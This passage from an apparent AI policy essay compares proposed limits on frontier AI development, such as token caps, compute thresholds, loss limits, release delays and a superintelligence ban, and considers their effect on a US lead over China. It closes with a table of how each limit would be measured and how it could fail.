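American companies might resist any of these limits for fear of falling behind China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on compute or AI-run research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in ability takes several times more compute, so giving up a large share of compute slows progress less than it might seem. Slower American progress would also leave Chinese developers with less to copy.

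The article also considers a rule that lets companies keep building models but makes them wait longer before releasing them. If copying saves Chinese developers six months, delaying release by six months might remove most of that advantage. But American companies could keep using their best models for research during the delay, so the rule would not slow the growth of capabilities.

If a token cap applied only in the United States, Chinese developers would have less American work to copy, but they could still train on as much text as they liked. A compute limit would concede less to them, because Chinese companies are short of chips and could not scale up as easily.

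None of these proposals relies on a cap on training data. The AI Futures Project comes closest, with two rules about where data comes from, but neither rule limits the amount.

| Limit | Proposal | What it restrains | How to measure it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | No hard ceiling so far | The amount of text in a training run | Logs, replay and compute records | Larger models, better methods and post-training |
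| Training compute | Scher and colleagues | Model size and tokens together | Chip registers, power use and training code | Better algorithms, or a threshold that is too high |
| Loss | OpenAI | The result of pretraining, whatever the method | Predictions on text kept out of training | Gains from reasoning, and scores that are hard to compare |
| Compute for research | AI Futures Project | Experiments and new training runs | Audits of how companies use their chips | Mislabelled work, and growth in total compute |
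| Use of new models in research | Amodei and Kaplan | How soon one model can help build the next | Access logs and auditors inside companies | Early internal use, and progress with older models |
| Superintelligence itself | Ban Superintelligence Act | The most capable systems | No agreed test | Detection may come too late |
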